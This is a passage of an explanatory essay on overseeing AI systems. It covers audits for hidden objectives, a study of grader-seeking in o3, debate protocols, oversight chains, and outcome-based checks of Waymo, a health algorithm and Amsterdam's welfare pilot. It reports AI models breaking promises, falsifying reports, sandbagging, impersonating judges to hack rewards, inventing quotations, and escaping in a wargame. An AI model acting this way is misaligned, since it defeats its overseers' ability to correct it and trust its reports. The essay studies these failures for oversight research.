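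How the researchers trained a behaviour into a model mattered even more. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models trained on demonstrations, with the stronger version of that training, and there no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. The best tool did especially well on the models trained on documents, probably because continuing plain text is close to what they were trained to do.

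Other researchers have found the same dependence. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model stated its planted bias and how often auditors who could only query the model found that bias. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that the results of interpretability tools on planted models depend strongly on the training method. The 58% success rate therefore partly reflects how easily these particular models revealed what had been planted in them.

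### Newer methods

Models can be trained to describe their own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made several hundred versions of a model, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single add-on, a small set of extra parameters, that made each version describe its behaviour when asked. On AuditBench, an agent with the add-on succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool.

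Shenoy and colleagues also tested the add-on with a copy of the auditing-game model that other researchers had built from a different base. With the add-on, the copy's answers described 16 of the 52 biases, compared with only two without it, but they never mentioned the aim of pleasing reward models. An auditor with this list could correct the chocolate bias, but wouldn't know to expect a new bias whenever the model read about one.

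Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for a suspected behaviour by measuring how quickly a model learns it. They train the model on blatant examples of the behaviour, but let the training change only a small share of the parameters it would normally adjust. A model that already behaves this way in some hidden context should need less change than one that doesn't. They first tried the method on five pairs of models, one with a hidden behaviour and one without. Ten attempts to provoke the behaviour with prompts had failed to tell the models in each pair apart, but this method distinguished them in all five pairs.

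The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found that the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes pretends to have run code, but had found no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues let training change 5% of the adjustable parameters, the model reached 64% of its full-training score for pretending to run code and 0% for each of the other two behaviours. The auditor has to suspect the behaviour, or something close to it, and write examples, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with alternatives in a realistic audit.

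### Whose side a model takes

The objective that Anthropic planted in 2025 could also arise by accident. During reinforcement learning, doing whatever the grader rewards scores well on almost any task. A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues its developers' intended goal will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates these two possibilities by changing what a model believes about its grader.

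They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents. For the first copy, the documents state that the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer single ones. For the second copy, they state the reverse. The choice has no effect on how the code runs. Both copies then write code, and the researchers calculate

gap = share of code with double quotation marks from the first copy − share from the second

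If the first copy used double marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 60 percentage points, which would mean the model followed the grader's preference over the users'. The gap would be negative if the model followed the users' preference instead.

The design avoids two problems. When the researchers described only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a change in behaviour didn't show whose preference they were following. And if a prompt stated what the grader wanted, a capable model might recognise that it was being tested and act accordingly. Training the model to believe this information, instead of stating it in the prompt, makes that less likely.

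To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, because the model had started out favouring the grader and hadn't learned its new role well. They may be right, but an auditor with an unfamiliar model couldn't tell a weakly learned objective from a faulty measurement.

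They then applied the method to four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions more strongly favoured the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. The balance between those other parties changed much less. This suggests that training specifically increased the grader's influence, although on some tasks the increase was small or uncertain.

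Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
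|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its word more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A tester who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that training had made the model more trustworthy. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports.

This is some of the best evidence so far about an objective that nobody planted, because it shows what the model does when two explanations of its good behaviour make different predictions. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. OpenAI did not release the versions without safety training, so the figures don't show how often the released o3 broke promises.

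### When an audit finds nothing

Planted objectives could be easier to find than unplanned ones. Researchers plant them by training a model on documents that state the objective or conversations that demonstrate it, and such narrow training tends to leave clear traces inside the network. But researchers also trained most of these models to hide what they had learned. A model that acquired an objective by accident might have had no such training and could reveal it readily.

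Auditors have found some unplanned faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. Passages produced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool suggested that the model had mistaken the user for a Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Here the tool explained behaviour that was already obviously strange, but the city is worried about a dispatch system that shows no visible sign of a fault.

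A failed search can also mislead. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors tried to find out which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. In the first phase, when they relied mainly on queries and transcripts, their predictions were worse than chance. They suspected all three models that weren't sandbagging and said they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging. A method based on the models' activations would have given somewhat better predictions, but the auditors didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

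A clean audit is evidence that a system has no hidden objective only to the extent that the audit would have found one. Suppose the city again starts with a 10% chance that its system has a hidden objective, and that auditors never report one that isn't there. If they detect 58% of hidden objectives, a clean audit lowers the probability to 4.5%. If they detect 22%, the probability falls only to about 8%. They would have to detect about 91% to lower it to 1%. Repeating the same audit may add little, as with tests that share a telltale feature.

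The city doesn't know which of these rates applies, because researchers measured them on models with planted objectives, and an objective in the city's own system may be easier or harder to find. Højmark and colleagues' method is also uncertain on a new model, because they had to revise their invented documents many times before it worked reliably. A gap of zero could mean either that the model doesn't favour the grader or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

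No model audited in these experiments was far more capable than its auditors. Human researchers investigated Claude 3.5 Haiku, and AuditBench used a newer model to investigate older ones. Some of the methods will probably become less effective as models improve. Marks and colleagues expect that models better at keeping secrets may not reveal them when an auditor writes the opening words of their replies. Højmark and colleagues warn that an advanced model might notice an implanted belief and suppress the behaviour that would reveal it.

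Tools built from the audited model may improve as the model does. In tests of the self-describing add-on, accuracy rose from 37.7% on a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% on one with 14 billion. That is encouraging, but even the larger model is small by current standards, and the auditors would be relying on a tool made from the system they suspect.

Most of these methods also work best when the auditor already has a particular suspicion. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that auditors limited to queries rarely detected a model's narrow hidden loyalty. Knowing whom the model served improved their chances, but the chances remained low. If the city's dispatch system were built on a language model, the city could teach two copies that residents and the ambulance inspectorate want opposite things, and see whom the system follows. But the experiment would not reveal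 that the system favoured a hospital company if nobody had thought to include that company.

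## Experiments in which weaker overseers check stronger systems

An overseer much weaker than a system can still supervise it if checking the system's work takes less ability than doing it. A planner may need days to find an ambulance rota that covers every shift and respects everyone's rest hours, but a clerk can confirm in an hour that the rota does both. If the planner also claims that no cheaper rota exists, the clerk can't confirm this by reading the rota and may have to search through as many alternatives as the planner did.

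Computer scientists similarly class a problem as in P if a computer can solve it in a reasonable time, and in NP if a computer can check a "yes" answer in a reasonable time when given suitable evidence, such as the finished rota. A weak overseer can therefore supervise a strong system on NP problems by requiring it to supply the evidence. For claims like "no cheaper rota exists", there may be no evidence short enough to check.

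### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematics provides the best case for weak overseers. Lean is a programming language in which people write proofs so that a computer can check every step. Its chief architect, de Moura, explains in *Lean* (2026) that users need to trust only a small core program, the kernel, and can export a proof and check it independently.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it.

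Anyone can run the Lean check without reading those messages or matching the ability of the system that sent them. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls the Lean version the part that matters most for this reason. Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Another OpenAI model wrote the Lean version, but a false step would fail the check whoever wrote it. Until very recently, writing proofs in this much detail was "excruciatingly tedious", according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). AI systems have now removed much of that tedium.

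Lean checks that a proof establishes a given statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the right one. The official Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and a proof of any of them resolves it. OpenAI proved statements C and D, and in its proof a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A breakdown with no outside force needs a separate proof. Someone who cared about that case would have to read the statement to notice the difference, because the Lean check would succeed either way.

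The mathematicians who posed the problem in 2000 could state exactly what would count as an answer. The city's residents voted to minimise deaths and lasting injuries without serving any district much worse than the rest, but nobody has defined "lasting" or "much worse" that precisely. Officials could adopt definitions, but residents could dispute whether these match what they voted for. A proof that the dispatch system saves lives would also need premises about traffic, illness and human behaviour, and Lean can't check whether those are true.

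A person can do some checking without any formal language. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person as a fallible verifier of a single model's answer. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If each check passed a false claim half the time, ten independent checks would all pass it about once in 1,000 attempts. If the person also botched one check in ten, and every botched check passed the claim, it would get through about once in 400. This is still quite good, but the city would need to know both error rates. A system that understands its overseers well could choose false claims that they are especially likely to pass.

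### Two systems arguing before a judge

Debate is an attempt to keep the advantage of easy checking on questions that have no formal statement. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge:

1. Two equally capable systems receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, and each can attack what the other has said.
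3. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each system learns to expose the other's mistakes.

In a debate about the crew left idle near a stroke patient, the dispatch system might forecast a cardiac arrest close by. Its opponent might reply that the forecast depends on a heart patient who moved away in March. The dispatcher can't evaluate the forecast but can look up the heart patient's address. If that patient has moved, the dispatch system loses, and over many debates it should learn not to rely on such claims.

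All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support it with an argument from complexity theory, which they illustrate with an example. Suppose a system claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when the true number is 78,498. Its opponent asks how many are in each half of the range. The two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is false, and the opponent picks a half with a false figure and asks again. About 20 halvings reduce the range to a single number, and doubling the original range would add only one more. The judge then only has to check whether that number is prime.

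If the judge can do only tractable computations and the debaters play perfectly, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a tractable amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A judge who only checks evidence from one system can settle only problems in NP. Irving and colleagues stress that these results are analogies, since nobody expects real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

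In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little the judge has to read. Suppose the first debater writes out the result of every step in a computation of a million simple logical steps, and the second names one step that it says is wrong. The judge then reads about 23 bits: 20 to identify the step, one for its claimed result and two for its inputs. For a computation a thousand times longer, the judge would read only about 10 more bits. This greatly reduces the human attention needed, provided that the second debater can find the error.

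### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debate experiments in which people played all the roles, mostly on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument so large that nobody could locate its fatal error. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but the honest one could only say that there was probably a mistake somewhere.

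They call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Fast tests can show that such a number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. Much of modern encryption relies on how hard that is to find out. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range, and almost every piece the judge examines will be free of factors.

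An honest argument can look much like a dishonest one to the judge, since both can be long and depend on many steps that nobody has time to check. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking ten at random finds the false one 1% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. They doubted that such arguments could justify many important decisions.

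One solution is to make the first debater write out everything in a form that a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that an honest debater with limited computing power can win under such rules. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person could check may be far too long for the system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

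In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then pick one of these claims and say whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

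Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten smaller claims, one of them false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, so the estimator's figure is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover divides that claim in the same way, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover is rewarded in proportion to the errors it can identify, so it gains little by hiding a flaw that it can't locate either.

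An honest prover can also lose under these rules if its argument is fragile, because an estimator can cast a little doubt on many claims at once. The protocol therefore guarantees success to honest provers only when small changes in the probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, most of the remaining studies still support that finding even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless. A long chain of inferences, each of which must hold, is much more fragile. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in its main theorem by redefining this condition.

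Rejecting some good arguments is acceptable if it means rejecting bad ones, as with incomplete methods of proof. A city could ask its dispatch system to justify a new hospital site with many independent pieces of evidence, and reject any plan that depends on a single elaborate forecast. It would lose some good plans, perhaps including ones that only a very capable system could have found. The theorem shows only that a successful estimator exists, and developers would still have to train one. The computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims at each step, so the prover must divide each claim into only a few.

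### Human judges and weaker models

Early experiments gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in studies up to 2024, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had all the same information, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

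Carro and colleagues tested human judges on ten unfamiliar subjects in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Their five experiments with people had 507 participants in all. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each, and the judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

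The improvement is real, but after the debate these judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Combining several judges by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters had not discussed, but this gain could easily be due to chance.

Weaker AI models made less consistent judges. In one set of tests, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance. When a panel of similar models discussed a case, the only judge with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than the only judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models.

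*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain why results vary so much. One model proposes an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a copy of that model critiques the answer and may agree or disagree with it. A weaker model judges whether the answer is right. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, raising a combined score for sorting right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 percentage points. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them.

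In one of the successful pairings, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone and the judge only 12.5%, so an overseer can be much worse at a task and still benefit from a critic. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement had no measurable benefit. A city with a limited budget could therefore buy one independent critique of each major decision instead of a full debate. However, Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, on problems with known answers.

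A judge is easier to exploit in training than in a single test, because the system being trained can learn which answers the judge approves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a smaller one. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge approved more and more answers, while the share that were correct fell.

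Training a critic alongside the solver to argue that each solution was wrong largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with peaks of 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points because, when nobody knows the true answers, developers cannot see accuracy falling and stop training in time.

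The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, and Kenton and colleagues think that critics will normally learn such tricks unless developers restrict them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. Giving the solver a second turn partly made up for the judge's weakness. The researchers also note that their two models had similar designs and training data, so a person overseeing a system far beyond human ability might face different failures.

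### Judging work that has no answer key

Researchers could score the judge in these experiments because somebody knew the right answer, but nobody has a verified answer to whether a proposed audit of an AI system would reveal its aims. Experienced researchers disagree about such questions, and AI overseers would have to judge them well before they could take over much of the work.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of the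 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%. Most of the other models did about as well as guessing.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The margin of error, roughly 10 percentage points, is too large to rank models reliably by these scores, but the scores show no sign that research judgement is improving along with general ability.

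The comparison may be a little unfair to the models. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong asked whether the humans had benefited from discussing their judgements, which the models could not do. Discussion seems to matter, since the researchers' estimated agreement with one another was 53% before it and 68% for judgements made with strong confidence afterwards. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

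Research judgement is easier to measure when an experiment can show who was right. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments for tasks whose results can be scored. At least two experts attempted each task with the same limits on computing power and time, and the best human attempt served as the baseline. A developer can train a model on scores like these, whereas training it to match 92 human preferences might mainly teach it to sound persuasive to the people who expressed them. Mowshowitz (2026) gives an informal example of this risk in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, where he found GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which was often not what the user wanted.

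### Overseers in a chain

If a system is too capable for people to check, they could check a weaker system and use it to check a slightly stronger one. Once approved, that system would check the next, and so on. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such a chain would work. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent that is usually more capable.

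They measured ability with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the opponent has score H in a game and the overseer has score G, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Each model had a score for each role in each game, and a general score from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. An overseer whose game score equals its opponent's has an even chance of winning, and one 400 points behind wins one game in 11. The researchers fitted lines relating general scores to game scores and used them to estimate success when the final system was 400 general points ahead of the first overseer. The estimates assume that the chain between the two has the number of steps that works best.

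| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players must find the one who is secretly working against them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four rates fall further when the gap is larger. Encouragingly, overseers gained more from general capability than their opponents did in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code the opponents gained more, mainly because better programmers more often wrote hidden code that worked, though they were no better at disguising it.

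Whether extra steps help depends on how strongly the task favours the overseer. The following figures apply the Elo formula to a 400-point gap, assuming that each extra point of general ability adds a point of skill in both roles. The steps divide the gap equally, and the chain succeeds only if every overseer wins.

| Overseer's chance against an equally capable opponent | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
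|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 91% | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 99% | 91% | 94% | 93% |

When the task gives neither side an advantage, a longer chain only adds opportunities to fail. Chains help most when the gap is large and the task strongly favours the overseer. For example, if an overseer had a 99% chance of success against a system of equal ability, a single overseer facing a gap of 800 points would succeed half the time, and a chain of five would succeed 88% of the time. Making checks easier therefore seems to deserve more effort than adding overseers.

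Even 88% is low for a public service, and the city would probably have to repeat the process for each new generation of systems. Engels and colleagues point out that if one failure is permanent, the chance of staying in control shrinks with every repetition. At 88% each time, the city would more likely than not have failed by the sixth round. But these are rough estimates from simple games in which the models played roles assigned in a prompt, and nobody knows whether the fitted lines hold for much stronger systems.

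### What an auditor may inherit

The formula assumes that every overseer is trying to win. Suppose an early auditor in the city's chain has acquired the aim of keeping ambulances near the old centre. It might approve a successor with the same aim, either because it favours that aim or because it sees nothing unusual in it. Each later auditor could do the same, and every report would be clean. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, UK AISI warns of a related danger, that AI systems that misbehave while helping with safety research could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect.

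An experiment in August 2026 found something like this blind spot. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes how Fornasiere and colleagues gave some copies of a model a fixation on Italian food and others a fixation on military submarines. They then turned copies of each kind into auditors that answer questions about another model's internal activity. Each auditor was good at detecting the fixation it didn't have and worse at detecting its own. The same pattern appeared in 20 models trained to keep a secret word. The auditors had no evident reason to hide a fixation on Italian food, so an inherited blind spot doesn't require an intention to deceive.

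In the same experiment, each auditor could still catch the other's fixation, so the city could hire auditors built on models from several developers and investigate whenever they disagree. Mixed panels also did better in Carro and colleagues' experiments. But developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so models from different companies may still share faults. For example, they could all separately develop a tendency to please graders.

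The city could also test each auditor in the chain before relying on it, by planting faults in copies of the system that the auditor will check. This would measure the auditor's blind spots, but only those that people had thought to look for. Where a claim can be stated exactly, auditors could supply Lean proofs, which are equally reliable whatever the aims of the system that wrote them. Kenton and colleagues observe that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next anyway, so the practical choice may be whether people test the chain.

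A chain also has to begin with a system that people have checked without relying on another AI system's assessment. In Anthropic's auditing game, only the teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective planted in it. The city would need at least that much access to the first auditor, and the company that built the auditor would have to grant it.

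## Deployed systems judged by their results

For years, regulators and researchers have judged automated systems in public use by outcomes such as crashes, medical diagnoses, fraud investigations and exhaust emissions, usually without seeing inside the systems. Some of these checks uncovered serious faults that the people running the systems had missed or hidden.

### Driverless taxis on city streets

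Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, runs the nearest real equivalent to the fleet that Weinberger imagined, though no public voted on its goal. The company's own standard for putting cars on the road is an absence of unreasonable risk, and it publishes a running comparison with human drivers. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower.

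The human figure comes from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It can't adjust for time of day because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. It raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that increase, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

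The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, made its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers. Companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to NHTSA, but until 2025 the rules covered even trivial scrapes, which human drivers rarely report. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They decided that only 22% of the 736 incidents would have been reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

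The two analyses agree that the cars crash less, but they differ widely on San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a 35% reduction in crashes that a person would report. Part of the difference arises because the analyses count different kinds of crash over different years. They also use different comparison groups. IIHS used drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its figures towards the crowded streets where its cars work. Both choices are defensible, which is a good reason for a public to settle the comparison group before it sees the results.

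Empty cars also lower the injury figures. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside, so fewer people were at risk. Fewer injuries are still a benefit, but that part of the reduction doesn't reflect how well the cars drive.

Outsiders can reproduce most of Waymo's calculation. The company publishes its mileage by location, the human benchmarks, and a list of its crashes with the identifiers of the federal reports. Outsiders cannot check the mileage, however, and no law requires a company to publish it. Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to hide an injury crash rate as high as that of human drivers, which seems very unlikely. The other companies publish too little mileage data for anyone to work out their crash rates.

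The companies also supply the crash reports. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise later agreed to a consent order with NHTSA for failing to report the crash fully. The people responsible for the car, rather than the car itself, had concealed the crash. Injured people, police officers and hospitals also keep records of serious crashes, which makes such omissions harder to hide.

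Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have driven too few miles in the areas studied to detect a difference. The existing comparison therefore can't show whether the cars would reduce road deaths as much as Weinberger imagined.

### The freeway ban

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026, despite these figures. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes the incidents that prompted the ban. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the construction incidents had involved no injuries or collisions.

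Waymo's published comparison could not have revealed this hazard. It covers only surface streets, and a car that speeds through a construction site without hitting anyone does not add to a count of injuries. The regulator counted how often cars entered closed lanes, which happens before anyone gets hurt. Residents who want both fewer injuries and obedience to traffic officers need a separate measure of each.

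The regulator also had evidence that an earlier repair had failed. Similar incidents in May had led Waymo to suspend its freeway service and update its software. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported at the end of July that the cars were about to return. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the department found cars had kept entering construction zones despite the corrective actions.

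NHTSA is investigating a similar pattern with school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations under investigation happened after the company said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). When a developer says it has fixed a fault, somebody has to keep counting violations to test whether the fix worked.

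Waymo suspended freeway driving in its other markets as well and issued two recalls. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). When Waymo announced them, it was still working on the remedy for the fault involving closed freeway lanes. California will lift its restrictions once Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults.

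The ban supports Weinberger's view that a public authority can control a machine it doesn't understand. Officials didn't need to know why the cars entered closed lanes. But the method depended on repeated failures, and on no construction worker happening to be in the way.

### A health algorithm with the wrong target

American hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and easier appointments. The stated goal of one widely used algorithm was to identify patients with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared its scores with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

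Researchers linked each patient's score to diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs from the following year. If the algorithm measured need equally well for everyone, Black and White patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. At the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8.

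The algorithm had learned to predict the cost of each patient's care. Black patients in the sample had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. Unequal access to care meant that less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. An algorithm that forecast spending perfectly would therefore still have underestimated how ill Black patients were.

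Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of chronic conditions. Changing the target cut the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%, without requiring anyone to redesign the learning method or explain individual scores.

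The fault was a mismatch between the goal and the training signal. An alignment audit that searched for a hidden objective would have found none, because the algorithm was doing what its makers had trained it to do. Publishing the target, as Coglianese and Lehr recommend, would at least have let outsiders ask whether cost was a good substitute for need, though it is a plausible one, since sicker people tend to need more expensive care. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* quotes Obermeyer as saying that "no one caught it", including the manufacturer, the hospitals, the doctors and the patients.

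The researchers could catch the problem because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, and medical records that the algorithm didn't produce. Outsiders rarely get all three. More accurate predictions of the same outcome would not have helped. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which revisits the case, argues that giving an algorithm more information can worsen its choices if it is predicting a substitute for what people want.

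### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

From 2021 Amsterdam developed Smart Check, an algorithm to pick out welfare applications that deserved further investigation, and set goals for its accuracy and bias before relying on it. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about an application and learned from past cases. A member of the city's enforcement staff would check each application it flagged. The city would use a pilot to decide whether this process was better for residents than the existing one, in which caseworkers chose whom to investigate.

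Early tests showed bias, so the city revised the algorithm and piloted it on live applications. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported that biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, in an investigation that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished. The system did not meet the city's goals for fairness and effectiveness, and the city abandoned it.

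Correcting the algorithm on old cases had not been enough to make it fair to new applicants. Only the live pilot could show this, so the case is a good argument for judging systems by their results. Stopping was easy because the city still had caseworkers who could do the job.

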